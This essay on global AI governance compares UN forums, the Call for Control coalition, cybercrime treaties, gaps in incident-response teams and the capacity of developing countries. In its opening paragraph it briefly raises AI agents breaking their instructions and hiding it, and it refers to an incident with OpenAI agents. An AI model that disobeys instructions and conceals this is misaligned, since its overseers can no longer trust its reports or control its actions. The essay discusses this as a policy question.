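The Panel's first comprehensive report, due in 2027 according to its July 2026 press release, could settle part of this. It would favour Ramaphosa and the other signatories of the Call for Control if several developers had fixed their ordinary security failings and outside testers still found agents breaking instructions and hiding it, more often as the models improved. Governments that rely on national law would have the better case if the behaviour became rarer with better training and careful security stopped the rest.

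It is easier to settle whether the danger is international. Someone could record where the developer, the computers and the victims were in each serious incident. If most incidents crossed a border, the Trump administration's reliance on the Justice Department would look inadequate. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports, though, and would miss incidents that companies don't disclose.

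### Do safety rules widen the gap between countries?

High-income countries have more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which investigate break-ins and help prevent more. Only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading global network, according to the World Bank, which relied on a 2024 source. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, shortened this to 500 teams against six, Global Issues reports. That is slightly misleading because the 500 are teams and the six are countries, and a rich country can have dozens of teams, many of them inside banks and phone companies.

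World Bank experts say that only 20% of low-income countries have fully functional teams, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. That would be around five of the about 25 low-income countries.

This gap affects what a safety rule would do. A rule might require a developer to warn every government when its AI agent finds a serious flaw in widely used hospital software. If a warning arrived on a Friday night, Denmark's team might call the hospitals and get the software fixed at most of them by Sunday. In a country without a team, the email might sit in a ministry inbox until Monday, and nobody there would know which hospitals use the software. Meanwhile, criminals who had heard about the flaw would be looking for computers that still had it. The rule would make Denmark safer but could leave the other country worse off.

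The damage could be large. In 2022, Costa Rica, which is much richer than any low-income country, declared a national emergency after criminals encrypted government data and demanded a ransom.

Response teams are fairly easy to create compared with AI companies, though. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic among the Bank's results. Reporting rules would probably narrow the gap if countries like these had working teams before warnings started to arrive. Ramaphosa's demand for investment at the same time as safeguards therefore makes sense for safety as well as fairness.

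Pakistan and India worried more that rules would keep them from building AI. The Panel's second brief, published on 22 November, gives them some reassurance. Countries can use existing systems, adapt models that anyone can download, or build smaller ones for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel says a country can adapt a language model at modest cost by renting computers and choosing local data carefully. It adds that data has the most reuse value but gets the least investment. A hospital in Lahore that wanted help reading X-rays, for example, would need good Pakistani X-rays more than it would need a frontier model.

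If the Panel is right, strict duties on frontier developers would do fairly little harm to most developing countries. But much of the Panel's advice depends on a supply of good open models, and the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. That decline began well before governments had strict safety rules, so companies may close their models whatever the UN does. A rule against publishing the most powerful models could still speed up the decline, and Pakistan would have good reason to object.

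UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary, also says that countries can work with native speakers on tests of how well models perform in those speakers' languages. A common rule requiring such tests would give speakers of Hausa or Sinhala something the market has often failed to provide.

Countries also need a part in writing the rules. In 2024, the UN counted 118 countries that were outside all seven major AI governance initiatives it covered. The count includes countries whose only connection to an initiative was through the African Union or the European Union. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States belonged to all seven. The United States now rejects global AI governance.

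Far more countries take part today. In April 2025, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration on AI in Kigali, and the declaration from India's summit in February 2026 has 89 signatures. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He can't have meant this literally, since it would leave at most 82 UN members with any experience, fewer than signed the Indian declaration. But many governments were clearly new to the subject.

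Attending a meeting is also easier than writing a technical standard. The World Bank reports that only a third of the members of the main international standards committee for AI come from developing countries. The committee's members help decide what words such as "safety" and "risk" mean in practice, and a laboratory in Nairobi may have to test a model against their definitions.

Governments could learn a lot from the effects of the first strict rules. If developers published fewer open models, raised prices or released products much later in poor countries, the warnings from Pakistan and Nigeria would look justified. Researchers would have to account for the decline in open models that was already under way. If small developers passed subsidised tests and found customers abroad, and more low-income countries had teams that could act on a warning, the evidence would favour South Africa's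 combination of duties and investment.

### Is a body of 193 states the right place?

Governments have written two cybercrime treaties, one in a small group and one at the UN. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention for signature in Budapest in 2001. It took effect in 2004, and about eighty countries have joined, including the United States. But India stayed out, partly because it had no role in the drafting, and South Africa signed but never ratified it. Russia refused to join and took the subject to the UN. The UN's convention received 96 signatures in just over a year, but it is still not in force.

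The smaller group produced a working treaty much sooner, while the UN process attracted governments that would not accept a text written by others. Both facts matter for AI. South Africa might resist a finished text from Europe or the G7, as India resisted the Budapest convention.

The Council of Europe has also written the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. Countries that join must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but can choose how to do so. Canada, Japan, Mexico, Peru and the United States have signed it, the World Bank reports, and Bangladesh has said it intends to ratify. Brazil, Egypt and Ghana are among the observers. The convention contains little on testing frontier models, so it would not satisfy the signatories of the Call for Control. It does show that a treaty from a small group can attract countries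 far from Europe.

Small groups and the UN have both done fairly well at providing scientific advice. The states that met at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers for it. In May 2026, Singapore brought researchers together to agree on priorities, which they published as the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The UN's Panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents about two months after the incident. It was probably able to move that quickly because only forty experts, not 193 governments, had to agree on the text.

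That independence may be hard to keep. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such panels depend on a fragile balance. Governments want advice that takes account of politics, and scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. A panel loses its authority if it fails to meet either need. A small group of friendly states may find it easier to avoid interfering with scientists, but the governments left out have less reason to believe their findings.

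In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the UN a leading force in AI governance. That is fair for discussion and scientific assessment, but the UN has not yet led on rules for developers. The World Bank doubts that divided governments will agree on a perfect global framework, and advises developing countries to build their own capacity while using every international channel open to them. It also points to a proposal from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, for a "global AI governance floor", a minimum that all countries would accept and smaller groups could go beyond.

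Dividing the work among several forums seems more promising than choosing one for everything. The United States and China can set up an emergency channel without consulting other countries, and a dozen countries with good laboratories can design a test faster than the General Assembly could. But if every country must report incidents, or poorer countries are to get money for testing, the countries affected need a vote on the terms. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the coalitions, the deal between Washington and Beijing, and the UN's processes might eventually come together at the UN. Nkosi's request could fit this approach, because the Assembly could promise a framework and leave much of the technical drafting to smaller groups.

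The next evidence will come from the Global Dialogue in May 2027. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation suggests that the Dialogue's new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide their consultations. If governments used those consultations to agree on a short list of specific measures, such as a shared definition of a serious incident, that would support South Africa's choice of the Assembly. If they produced only another summary of views, while the signatories of the Call for Control agreed on a common test and wrote it into their laws, the smaller coalition would have the stronger case. That case would be stronger still if Nigeria or India then adopted the test, because neither had signed the Call at its launch.
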